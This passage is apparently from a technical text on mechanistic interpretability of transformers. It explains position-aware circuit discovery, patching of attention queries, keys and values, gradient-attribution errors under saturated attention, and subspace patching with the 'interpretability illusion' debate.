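When all prompts share one template, ACDC can use positions directly. Conmy and colleagues ran it on gendered pronouns, using prompts like "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small should continue with "he". With separate nodes for the main tokens, the circuit showed that information about gender first moves from the name to "is", and late heads then read it from there. A graph without positions could contain the same heads and MLPs without showing this intermediate step.

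Running ACDC this way is slow because the number of edges to test grows with every position. Haklay and colleagues instead extended EAP to create position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which gives each component a separate node at every position. Ordinary EAP can score the edges between components at the same position, but it lacks edges between positions, which exist only inside attention heads.

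Take a head that attends from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$. PEAP recomputes the head's output at $i$ with one ingredient from the corrupted run, and scores the edge as

$$g = (h'_i - h_i)^\top\, \nabla_{h_i} m$$

where $h_i$ is the head's normal output at $i$, $h'_i$ the recomputed one and $m$ the metric. There are three such edges for each pair of positions: one replaces the value at $j$, one the key at $j$, and one the query at $i$, but only in its match with the key at $j$. For the value edge, the attention weights stay the same and the change is simply

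$$h'_i - h_i = A_{ij}\, W_O\, (v'_j - v_j)$$

PEAP recomputes the softmax for the key and query edges, so saturated attention isn't a problem at this step. It uses a linear approximation only for the effect of the head's output on the metric.

In the docstring model, the two roles of head 1.4 would now have separate edges. One runs from "size" to the comma within the definition, and the other from "size" to "param" within the docstring. (Haklay and colleagues didn't test PEAP on this task.)

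To build a circuit, they start from the logits at the last position and repeatedly add the edge with the highest absolute score among those leading into the circuit, until it reaches the size they want. They then remove any nodes with no path from the input.

### Prompts of different lengths

Averaging a position's scores over many prompts makes sense only if the position plays the same role in all of them. The ninth token might be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next. Wang and colleagues handled this on IOI by hand-picking five tokens that occur in every template, such as S2 and END.

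Haklay and colleagues generalise this with a schema, which divides every prompt in a dataset into the same labelled spans in the same order. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the span "subject" contains "war", and in another prompt it might contain "Black Plague". The circuit then has one node per component and span. An edge between two spans gets the sum of the scores of all token-level edges between them, averaged over the dataset $D$:

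$$g(s_1 \to s_2) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\; \sum_{i \in s_1,\; j \in s_2} g_x(i \to j)$$

(Here $i$ is the earlier token and $j$ the later one.) This sum keeps the signs, so an edge's scores can cancel if it helps at one token of a span and hurts at another. Scores from different prompts can cancel in the same way. Wide spans therefore bring back some of the cancellation that splitting by position is meant to prevent.

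Writing a schema by hand takes work and some knowledge of the studied model, so Haklay and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. It drafted three schemas from small samples, merged them into one, and applied the result to each prompt. In a second version, they also told it which tokens strongly influenced the studied model's answer, according to gradients. Two other models of the time, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, didn't apply schemas reliably enough.

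On the Greater-Than task, the schema made with the gradient information separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as a human-made schema did, while the one made without it put all four digits into one span. This matters because the model has to copy the century but compare the last two digits. Small circuits from the coarser schema were less faithful than those from the finer one.

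The automatic schemas varied in quality from run to run. On IOI prompts for GPT-2 small, three runs without the gradient information gave valid divisions for 48%, 92% and 89% of the prompts. Haklay and colleagues used the best run for their main results.

### Results with position-aware circuits

They tested PEAP on IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and on IOI and a gender-bias task in Llama-3-8B. The main measure was how often the circuit's top prediction matched the model's. In every case, circuits that distinguished token positions reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that didn't. On Greater-Than, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Automatic schemas that used gradient information did about as well as human-made ones, and slightly better on IOI in Llama-3-8B, perhaps because the human schema was designed with GPT-2 small in mind.

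Part of this advantage comes from how circuit size is counted. A circuit without positions has to include each edge at every position, so on a 15-token prompt a single edge counts about 15 times, even if it matters at only one position. PEAP can drop the other 14 copies. This makes the circuit more precise, but the circuit without positions doesn't necessarily contain many times more distinct connections.

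In the gender-bias prompts, Llama-3-8B wrongly links a pronoun to the profession that fits a stereotype. For example, in "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", "she" is the doctor, but the model answers "nurse". Small circuits often gave the correct answer, but as the circuits grew, the biased answer replaced it. A single faithfulness score would hide this change, which was stronger when the circuits separated token positions. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components affect both answers, though they didn't examine individual components.

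*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) applied PEAP to larger and newer models. It studied how five Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, rate texts on a scale. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges at their exact positions recovered nearly all of the difference in rating between the clean and corrupted prompts. Restoring random edges recovered almost nothing.

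They also had to keep scores from cancelling out when averaged. The clean prompt deserved the higher rating in half of their prompt pairs and the corrupted prompt did in the other half, so an edge that carries the judgment would have a positive score in some pairs and a negative one in others. They multiplied each pair's scores by +1 or −1 to make the directions agree before averaging.

However, Feldhus and colleagues ignored token positions when they compared tasks, so a head counts as shared even if it works at different positions in the two tasks. By this measure, any two tasks in Gemma-3-12B shared about half or more of their components. To support the comparison, they copied the activations of shared components from a rating prompt into a yes-or-no prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the verdict in at least 99% of pairs on three tasks. On one of these tasks, judging whether one sentence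 follows from another, it changed the verdict in fewer than 5% of pairs in the other four models. Feldhus and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to the later components that turn a judgment into an answer. They acknowledge that the shared components' activations could also be specific to the format, which would mean that the same heads do somewhat different things in the two formats.

### Contextual decomposition

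*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), which scores heads at single positions without the patching or gradients that PEAP uses to score edges. CD-T splits a head's output at one position into two parts. The irrelevant part $\gamma$ is the output's mean over corrupted prompts, and the relevant part $\beta$ is the output minus that mean. CD-T then carries both parts forward through the network, using rules that keep their sum equal to the real activation at every step.

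For a set of target nodes $T$ inside the model, the head's score is

$$R = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\lVert \beta_t \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma_t \rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The search starts with the model's output as the target, where the score is the task metric applied to $\beta$. It picks the heads with the highest scores, removes those that don't help, and makes the rest the next targets.

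Hsu and colleagues describe the method as free of approximations. The two parts do always add up to the true activation, but the rules for dividing them are a choice. In attention, a match between a query and a key expands into four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i^{\beta} \cdot k_j^{\beta} + \left( q_i^{\beta} \cdot k_j^{\gamma} + q_i^{\gamma} \cdot k_j^{\beta} + q_i^{\gamma} \cdot k_j^{\gamma} \right)$$

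CD-T counts only the first term as relevant. If a head changes a later head's query while the keys at the attended tokens stay the same, its effect is in the second term and counts as irrelevant. S-inhibition heads work largely this way on IOI, yet CD-T gave high scores to three of the four. Its scores can therefore be useful for finding heads, but they don't estimate the effect of ablating the head at that position.

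In that analysis, Hsu and colleagues also took the positions to search from Wang and colleagues' circuit, so it doesn't show that CD-T would have found the right positions on its own. Their main result, an average AUC of 0.97 against hand-made circuits on three tasks, comes from whole heads that weren't split by position. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC often took hours.

Splitting by position didn't always help. On IOI, the most faithful circuit used heads at single positions and needed only 0.4% of all such nodes. On Greater-Than and docstring, the best circuits used whole heads, with 5.5% and 31.3% of the nodes respectively. The docstring circuit therefore contained head 1.4 as a single node, although CD-T could have split it. It left out head 2.0, which carries "size" to the next name, as well as heads 0.2 and 0.4. The absence of 0.2 and 0.4 is unsurprising, since CD-T used the same kind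 of corrupted prompts for this task as ACDC.

### Limits of splitting by position

Even with schemas, prompts must be aligned. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. IOI prompts use both orders of the two names, so an edge from one name to the other would point forwards in one order and backwards in the other. Haklay and colleagues therefore treated the two orders as separate datasets. Putting both names into one span instead would have mixed their signals, which the analyst wants to keep separate. Feldhus and colleagues needed clean and corrupted prompts with equal numbers of tokens.

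Splitting by position also makes the graph large. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges before the split. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the split graph has about $32{,}000\,n$ edges within positions and about $216\,n^2$ between positions, with three for each head and pair of positions. Graphs for IOI prompts average about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. A 1,000-token prompt would give roughly 250 million edges in GPT-2 small, most of them between positions. Feldhus and colleagues had about 1.46 million candidate edges for one task in Gemma-3-12B, and the compute needed for patching limited them to between 100 and 500 prompt pairs per task.

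These drawbacks are one reason to merge positions, and recent studies still do. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different ACDC circuits for a copying task were interchangeable, but they note that the circuits' edges don't distinguish positions. The model could therefore still treat common and rare words differently at particular tokens.

Finally, a head can have more than one role at the same position. Splitting by position wouldn't separate the roles of the invented head 7.5, which performs both at the final word. Nor would it fully separate the behaviours of head 1.4. After a comma, three random words and another comma, this head attends to the most recent tokens. When the researchers replaced the third word with an equals sign, the head seemed to behave like an induction head, even though it was still attending from a comma. They think this helps with default values, as in "size=None,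 files=", where the token just before the comma is "None" and the head has to look further back to find the argument's name. In a dataset that mixes functions with and without default values, a node for head 1.4 at the comma would therefore still combine two behaviours.

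## Patching queries, keys and values separately

When patching a head's output at one position changes the prediction, the head may have attended to a different token or read different information from the same token. Patching the head's queries, keys and values separately can distinguish these cases. It also separates some roles that a head performs at the same position.

### What each patch tests

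Each of the three vectors answers a different question about a head that reads at position $i$ from an earlier position $j$:

- **The query at $i$** determines what the head looks for. Patching it tests whether information at the reading position affects where the head attends.
- **The key at $j$** determines which queries match that token. Patching it tests whether something marks the token as a place to attend.
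- **The value at $j$** determines what the head carries over once it attends there. Patching it leaves the attention weights unchanged.

With noising, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the head's queries, keys and values at every position.
2. Run the clean prompt and replace one of these vectors, such as the query at the final word.
3. If the vector is a query or a key, recompute the attention weights. Then average the values and let the rest of the model run normally.
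4. Record the attention weights as well as the logit difference.
5. Repeat for the other vectors, and then for pairs of them.

Every later position that reads from a token uses that token's key and value. To study one of these positions, the experimenter should swap the key and value only in that position's calculation.

The separate effects needn't add up to the effect of patching the whole head. If $A'$ and $v'$ are the attention weights and values on the corrupted prompt, the head's averaged value changes by

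$$r'_i - r_i = \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\, v_j + \sum_j A_{ij} (v'_j - v_j) + \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})(v'_j - v_j)$$

Patching the query and all the keys gives the first term, and patching all the values gives the second. The third term appears only when the values change along with the query and keys.

Patching values separately at each position reveals both roles of the invented head 7.5. Its name role reads from "Mary" and its opener role reads from the second "John". Their effects nearly cancel when the analyst patches the head's whole output, but patching only the value at "Mary" changes the logit difference by −2.0, and patching only the value at the second "John" changes it by +1.8.

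Patching keys gives less clear-cut results. If the head does not attend to "Mary" with the new key, the effect is the same as blocking attention to that token, and the logit difference falls by 3.8.

| Query | Key | Value | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Small | Information at the reading position decides where the head attends |
| Small | Large | Small | Something at the source marks it as the place to attend |
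| Small | Small | Large | The head attends to the same place but finds different content there |
| Large | Large | Small | The head probably compares the query with the key, so patch both together |
| Small | Small | Small, but the whole head has a large effect | The effect needs several inputs to change at once |

A small effect can also mean that the two prompts don't differ in that input. A head can matter even if its query is the same on both prompts, so Kramár and colleagues score each head's output as well as its three inputs.

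### The inputs of the name movers

In the usual summary of the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, and the values carry the name. Wang and colleagues tested the effect on the queries directly but inferred the role of the values.

Path patching replaced each earlier head's direct contribution to the name movers' queries at END with its contribution on prompts that used three new names. Patching each of the four S-inhibition heads significantly reduced the logit difference. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to the indirect object.

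*Interpretability in the Wild* didn't patch the name movers' values. Its evidence about them comes from a copying test, which simulated each head attending fully to a name. The test used the residual stream after the first MLP, whereas the name movers actually read the residual stream in layers 9 and 10, after other components have added to it. The paper didn't patch the keys either, reasoning that the indirect object comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task.

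The summary is probably right, but these experiments don't compare the three inputs on equal terms. Two more patches would do so. Patching in the value at "Mary" from a prompt that has "Alice" instead should make the head write "Alice" without changing its attention. Patching in the query at END from a prompt in which Mary is the giver should move the attention to John.

A related experiment supports the second prediction. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with the output those heads gave on prompts where the two people had swapped roles. The name movers then attended to S1 and copied it, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16.

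Other heads in the circuit depend on different inputs. Path patching to the S-inhibition heads had the most effect through their values, some effect through their keys, and no significant effect through their queries. The previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 affected the induction heads' keys at S1+1, and no head had a significant effect through the induction heads' queries.

In separate patches, the duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 each appeared to affect the S-inhibition heads through both keys and values, but in opposite directions. Patching their output into all the inputs at once would have partly hidden this.

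### Why gradients fail when attention is saturated

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching every query, key and value separately on a 15-token prompt takes $144 \times 3 \times 15 = 6{,}480$ runs for each pair of prompts. Gradient estimates take much less compute, but they can be very inaccurate for queries and keys.

Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, whose attention scores (the matches that enter the softmax) are 10 and 0. The first token gets a weight of

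$$A_1 = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + e^{0}} \approx 0.99995$$

A patched query reverses the scores to 0 and 10, so nearly all the attention moves to the second token. The gradient at the starting point gives no hint of this:

$$\frac{\partial A_1}{\partial s_1} = A_1 (1 - A_1) \approx 0.000045$$

The gap between the scores changes by 20, from +10 to −10, so the linear estimate is a fall of $20 \times 0.000045 \approx 0.0009$. The true fall is 0.9999, about 1,100 times as large. Starting from the corrupted run wouldn't help, because the curve is just as flat at that end. Nearly all of the fall happens in between, where the two scores are close.

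Small weights have the same problem as weights near one. A token with almost no attention has a tiny gradient, even if a new key would attract all the attention to it. According to *LASER* (2024), about 80% of attention weights were below 0.001 during the training of a 2.2-billion-parameter language model.

### Recomputing the attention

AtP\*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, avoids this error by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them. For a query at position $i$, the steps are:

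1. Save the query from the corrupted run, and the keys and attention weights from the clean run.
2. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys to get new weights $A'_{ij}$.
3. Multiply each change in weight by the metric's gradient with respect to that weight, and add up the results:

$$\hat{g}_{q_i} = \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij}) \frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

Replacing the key at one token can change the attention of every later position, so the estimate for a key also sums over those positions. Making these estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

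To compare the estimates on the two-key example, suppose the first token adds 2.0 to the logit difference when it gets all the attention, and the second adds nothing. The second-order corrections in the table come from *When Attribution Patching Lies* and also account for the curvature.

| Method | Change in $A_1$ | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.0009 | −0.002 |
| Gradient with second-order correction | −0.010 | −0.02 |
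| Second-order correction in five steps | −0.86 | −1.72 |
| AtP\* | −0.9999 | −2.00 |
| Exact patch | −0.9999 | −2.00 |

A second-order correction barely helps, because the curvature at the starting point is tiny too. Dividing the patch into five steps works much better, because some steps fall on the steep part of the curve. AtP\* is exact here only because the example's logit difference is linear in the attention weights.

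The error is common in real models. In Pythia-12B, many of the inputs wrongly ranked low using the plain gradient were queries and keys, and patching them changed the attention a lot. Recomputing the attention corrected most of these errors. AtP\* also corrects for nodes whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues recommend both corrections for a single pair of prompts, but only the attention correction when studying attention heads over many prompts. They also advise checking the top candidates by actually patching them.

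AtP\* still treats everything after the attention weights as linear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* argues that local corrections like this one are incomplete because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. But the paper compared local and network-wide curvature using MLP neurons and left AtP\* out of its main comparison of methods, so it is unclear how much error remains for queries and keys.

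### Explaining an attention score by pairs of features

A query patch can show that the query matters without showing what in the query matters. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced QK attributions for this purpose. They use SAEs to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of learned features:

$$x_i = \sum_a z_a(i)\, d_a + b + e_i$$

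Here $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $z_a(i)$ its strength at position $i$, $b$ a constant and $e_i$ the part that the features miss. An attention score is a product of something computed from $x_i$ and something computed from $x_j$, so it expands into a sum over pairs of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes this out in full. With $q_a = W_Q d_a$, $k_c = W_K d_c$, and $q_b$ and $k_b$ for the constant parts, the score is

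$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \left( \sum_{a,c} z_a(i)\, z_c(j)\; q_a \cdot k_c + \sum_a z_a(i)\; q_a \cdot k_b + \sum_c z_c(j)\; q_b \cdot k_c + q_b \cdot k_b \right)$$

plus terms that involve the errors. The analyst sorts the terms by size and reads the labels of the features in the largest ones. The list can be short. For one example text, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) found that a single pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other.

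Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found two groups of heads that attend from the colour to "banana". Pairs of "yellow" and "banana" features raise the attention scores of the "concordance" heads and lower those of the "discordance" heads, while pairs of "red" and "banana" features do the opposite. The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

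To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the query input of these heads on the prompt with "yellow", weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also distinguished $18 + 5 = 23$ from $18 + 6 = 23$. The heads may therefore have one broad role, checking whether two things fit together, though Kamath and colleagues say that the range of properties they can check needs further study.

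The researchers state several limits:

- The method explains a score, but attention depends on competition between scores. To learn why a head attended to one token, an analyst may need to know why it ignored the others, and so far only manual inspection finds the important inhibitory effects.
- Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key calculations according to position. This affects the scores without appearing in the residual stream.
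- In one of their examples, the parts that the SAEs missed hid the inputs the researchers wanted to trace.
- Their labels for heads describe what the heads do on the prompt studied, and they don't expect the heads to do only that elsewhere.

The first limit is that a term can rank high in the sorted list without affecting attention. The terms $z_a(i)\; q_a \cdot k_b$ and $q_b \cdot k_b$ are the same for every source token, so the softmax cancels them. It is therefore safer to rank terms by how much they differ between the attended token and the other source tokens.

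### Effects that need two changes at once

An induction-like head shows why the procedure includes patching inputs in pairs. Suppose the head attends from a name to an earlier mention of the same name, and the corrupted prompt replaces Mary with Alice in both places. Patching only the query or only the key breaks the match, because one then encodes Alice and the other Mary. Patching both restores the match and the original attention. The separate results correctly show that the head needs a match, but adding them would predict that patching both causes a large change, when it causes none.

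*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which separate changes have no effect. Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing the attention score of either of the first two tokens shifts its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both scores lowers the output to 0. Edin and colleagues call this compensation attention self-repair and found cases of it in every input they tested.

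Noising one key at a time would miss both tokens, while denoising would find them, as with two heads that can substitute for each other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves this in general for such "OR gates".

Scores for queries and keys can also count the same effect twice. In another example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, for an attention score of 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient estimates through the query and the key add up to 360. Exact patches also add up to 360, because setting either the query or the key to zero removes all 180.

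Edin and colleagues built a gradient method, GIM, that halves such estimates and approximates the effect of changing several attention scores together. On the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, its circuits averaged a faithfulness score of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method that covered every task. The score can exceed 1 because it rewards circuits that outperform the full model. However, *When Attribution Patching Lies* found that GIM estimated the effects of single heads worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. These results are compatible because GIM is designed to estimate the effect of joint changes, so the better choice depends on which intervention an analyst wants to predict.

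The size of an interaction is easy to calculate once the analyst has patched both inputs together. For a query and a key it is

$$I = E(q, k) - E(q) - E(k)$$

where $E$ is the change in the metric. If each separate patch of the name-matching head lowers the logit difference by 2.0 and the joint patch does nothing, $I$ is +4.0.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied interaction terms for whole heads. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they ranked heads by noising and by denoising, whose results differ by exactly an interaction term. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when it used three new ones. These results suggest that using prompts that differ less keeps interaction terms small, which would make separate patches easier to interpret. Testing every pair of inputs is rarely practical,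 since even one head on a 15-token prompt has 45 query, key and value vectors, which form 990 pairs. It is sensible to start with the tokens that get the most attention and with queries and keys that seem to match.

### Roles that stay mixed

Separate patching cannot distinguish two roles that use the same query, key and value. In "At the store, John gave a drink to", "John" is both the only name and the first word of the clause, so both roles of head 7.5 would read from "John". Patching any of the three vectors would affect both roles.

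A single query can also carry several signals. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. They separated the two with prompts that changed only one signal at a time. Reversing the position signal took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name signal lowered it only to 1.77. Patching the whole query replaces both signals, so it can't show how much each contributes.

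QK attributions can sometimes separate such signals. Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "Aunt Mary" after reading about "Aunt Mary Sue" earlier in the text. They found that two independent matches contributed to the same attention scores. One linked "Mary" to the token after an earlier "Mary", and the other linked features for the names of aunts and uncles.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found something similar in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B without a feature dictionary. Their prompts listed nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held, say, the jam. Some heads found the right box partly by the object's place in the list and partly by the object itself. Changing the part of the keys that encoded one of these moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both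 parts moved most of it. The two parts did not fully explain the attention scores, so these keys may contain further signals.

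## Patching a subspace of a head's activations

An experimenter who knows the direction of one signal in a query, key, value or head output can replace only that part of the vector. Subspace patching can therefore, in principle, separate two roles that are active at the same position and read from the same token. Finding the right direction is hard, and a patch along a badly chosen one can change the output exactly as expected without affecting anything the model normally uses.

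### The formula

Let $h$ be an activation in the run that receives the patch and $h'$ its value on the other prompt. The columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen subspace. The patched activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h + P P^\top (h' - h)$$

The product $PP^\top$ keeps the part of the difference that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. For a single unit vector $v$ this becomes

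$$\tilde{h} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was.

Suppose the name role of the invented head 7.5 writes $2u_1$ and its opener role writes $2u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unit vectors. Each unit along $u_1$ adds 1.0 to the logit difference, each unit along $u_2$ subtracts 0.9, and the head writes nothing on the corrupted prompt. Patching the whole head then changes the logit difference by −0.2, as before. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular, patching along $u_1$ changes it by −2.0 and patching along $u_2$ changes it by +1.8, so each patch removes the effect of only one role.

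Overlapping directions spoil this. If the cosine between $u_1$ and $u_2$ is 0.6, the projection onto $u_1$ also picks up 0.6 of the opener role's output. The patch removes $2 + 1.2 = 3.2$ units along $u_1$ and overstates the name role's effect as −3.2. The remedy is to measure the difference with a vector $p$ that ignores the opener role, and still write along $u_1$:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \big(p \cdot (h' - h)\big)\, u_1, \qquad p = \frac{u_1 - c\, u_2}{1 - c^2}, \qquad c = u_1 \cdot u_2$$

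Since $p \cdot u_1 = 1$ and $p \cdot u_2 = 0$, the effect is −2.0 again. But choosing $p$ this way requires knowing the directions of both roles, and analysts usually know only the one they were looking for.

### Finding the directions

The simplest method takes the average activation on two classes of prompt, say those where the repeated name comes first and those where it comes second, and subtracts one from the other:

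$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_1 - \bar{h}_2}{\lVert \bar{h}_1 - \bar{h}_2 \rVert}$$

This method needs no training, but it finds whatever differs between the classes, whether or not the model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example of information that a model contains but doesn't use. A probe, a simple model trained to read a property off the activations, found a subspace that encoded distance. Removing 2, 4 or 8 dimensions of this subspace had no effect on behaviour, while removing the same number of random dimensions substantially reduced accuracy.

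A head's own weights also supply directions. The singular value decomposition writes the product of its output and value matrices as

$$W_O W_V = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k w_k^\top$$

Each term reads the residual stream along $w_k$ and writes along $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such terms. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, gave every term a learned weight $m_k$ between 0 and 1. A term with weight $m_k$ reads a mixture of the clean and corrupted activations, $m_k x + (1 - m_k) x'$, and training minimises

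$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{masked model}) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

so a term keeps its clean input only if the prediction depends on it. On IOI, a small share of the terms was enough to reproduce the model's behaviour closely, including in the name movers. They conclude that a single head contains several subfunctions along different directions. The masks alone are weaker evidence than that, because a mask fitted on IOI shows which directions IOI needs and leaves open what the others do. Fitting a second mask on digit copying, for head 10.2 for instance, would test whether the head uses different directions for its two roles.

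Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns the directions from the patch's effect. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm with a named variable, such as "which name position is repeated". The procedure for a single direction is as follows:

1. Take pairs of prompts that differ in the variable, and work out what the model should answer if only that variable changed.
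2. Start from a random unit vector $v$ and patch along it from one prompt into the other.
3. Adjust $v$ by gradient descent to make the expected answer $y'$ more likely, which means minimising $-\sum \log p(y' \mid \tilde{h})$ over the pairs.
4. Test the finished direction on new pairs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs that give the expected answer. The original method needs the number of dimensions in advance, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended it to learn that number too. (SAEs provide yet another set of directions, which don't depend on a chosen variable.)

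The loss in DAS depends only on the model's output, so the direction $v$ that gradient descent finds may not be one the model uses when nobody intervenes.

### How a patch can wake a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed what can go wrong. For a patch along $v$ to change the answer, activations along $v$ must differ between the two prompts, and changing them must be able to affect the output. One direction can satisfy both conditions by combining two unrelated ones:

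$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \left( v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}} \right)$$

The activation's value along the disconnected direction differs between the prompts but has no effect downstream. Changing the value along the dormant direction could change the output, but that value is the same on both prompts. Patching along either direction alone therefore doesn't change the output. Patching along their sum shifts the dormant value by half the difference in the disconnected value.

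Their smallest example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden units and one output. The hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the output is

$$0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

All of this comes from the third unit. The first has an output weight of zero, and the second is always zero. Now patch from an input $x'$ along $(1, 1, 0)$, which as a unit vector is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections of the two activations differ by $(x' - x)/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds

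$$\frac{x' - x}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = \left( \frac{x' - x}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; 0 \right)$$

and the hidden values become

$$\left( \frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; x \right)$$

The new output is $2 \cdot \frac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'$. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the hidden values go from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output goes from 1 to 5. The patch works perfectly, although neither unit it changed contributes to the output in normal runs, and the unit that does contribute kept its old value. No input can produce the patched state, because the second unit is zero for every input.

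### The IOI experiment

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. An illusion could easily arise in the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that use their position signal. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 hidden values also pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the space, have no effect on the MLP's output.

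They used DAS to find a direction for the position signal in this MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the final token. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the names, and a successful patch makes the model prefer the subject. The second column of the table below gives the share of the logit difference that the patch removed. At 100%, the model favors neither name on average, and a negative value means the patch increased the model's preference for the right answer.

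| Patch | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the name movers' queries can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

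Patching the MLP direction removed almost half the logit difference, while patching the whole activation that contains it removed none. Most of the effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, which can't affect the output by itself. The test prompts used new names, objects and templates, so DAS had not simply overfitted. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect. An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names, so finding an effective direction at this site is no evidence that the MLP takes part in the task.

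The residual stream direction passed the same tests. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The S-inhibition heads write to this residual stream direction. The residual stream is a safer place to search than the MLP because everything earlier layers have computed at that position passes through it, whereas the real signal bypasses a patch at the MLP.

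A single head lies between these cases. Its output matrix maps 64 dimensions into 768, so if the matrix has full rank, every direction of the head's averaged value reaches the residual stream. The head therefore lacks the large disconnected space that the MLP has. But the same kind of illusion is still possible, because some of what the head writes may not affect later components, and the real signal may pass through other heads instead.

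### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, don't dispute the calculations but reject the word "illusion". They think what it describes are facts about distributed representations, which a good method ought to find.

Their main argument is that, in the small network, the good direction fails the test that Makelov and colleagues used against the bad one. The right direction there is clearly $(0, 0, 1)$, but part of it is disconnected because the output depends only on the component along $(0, 2, 1)$. Removing the disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives 1.8, which is only 20% of the full effect.

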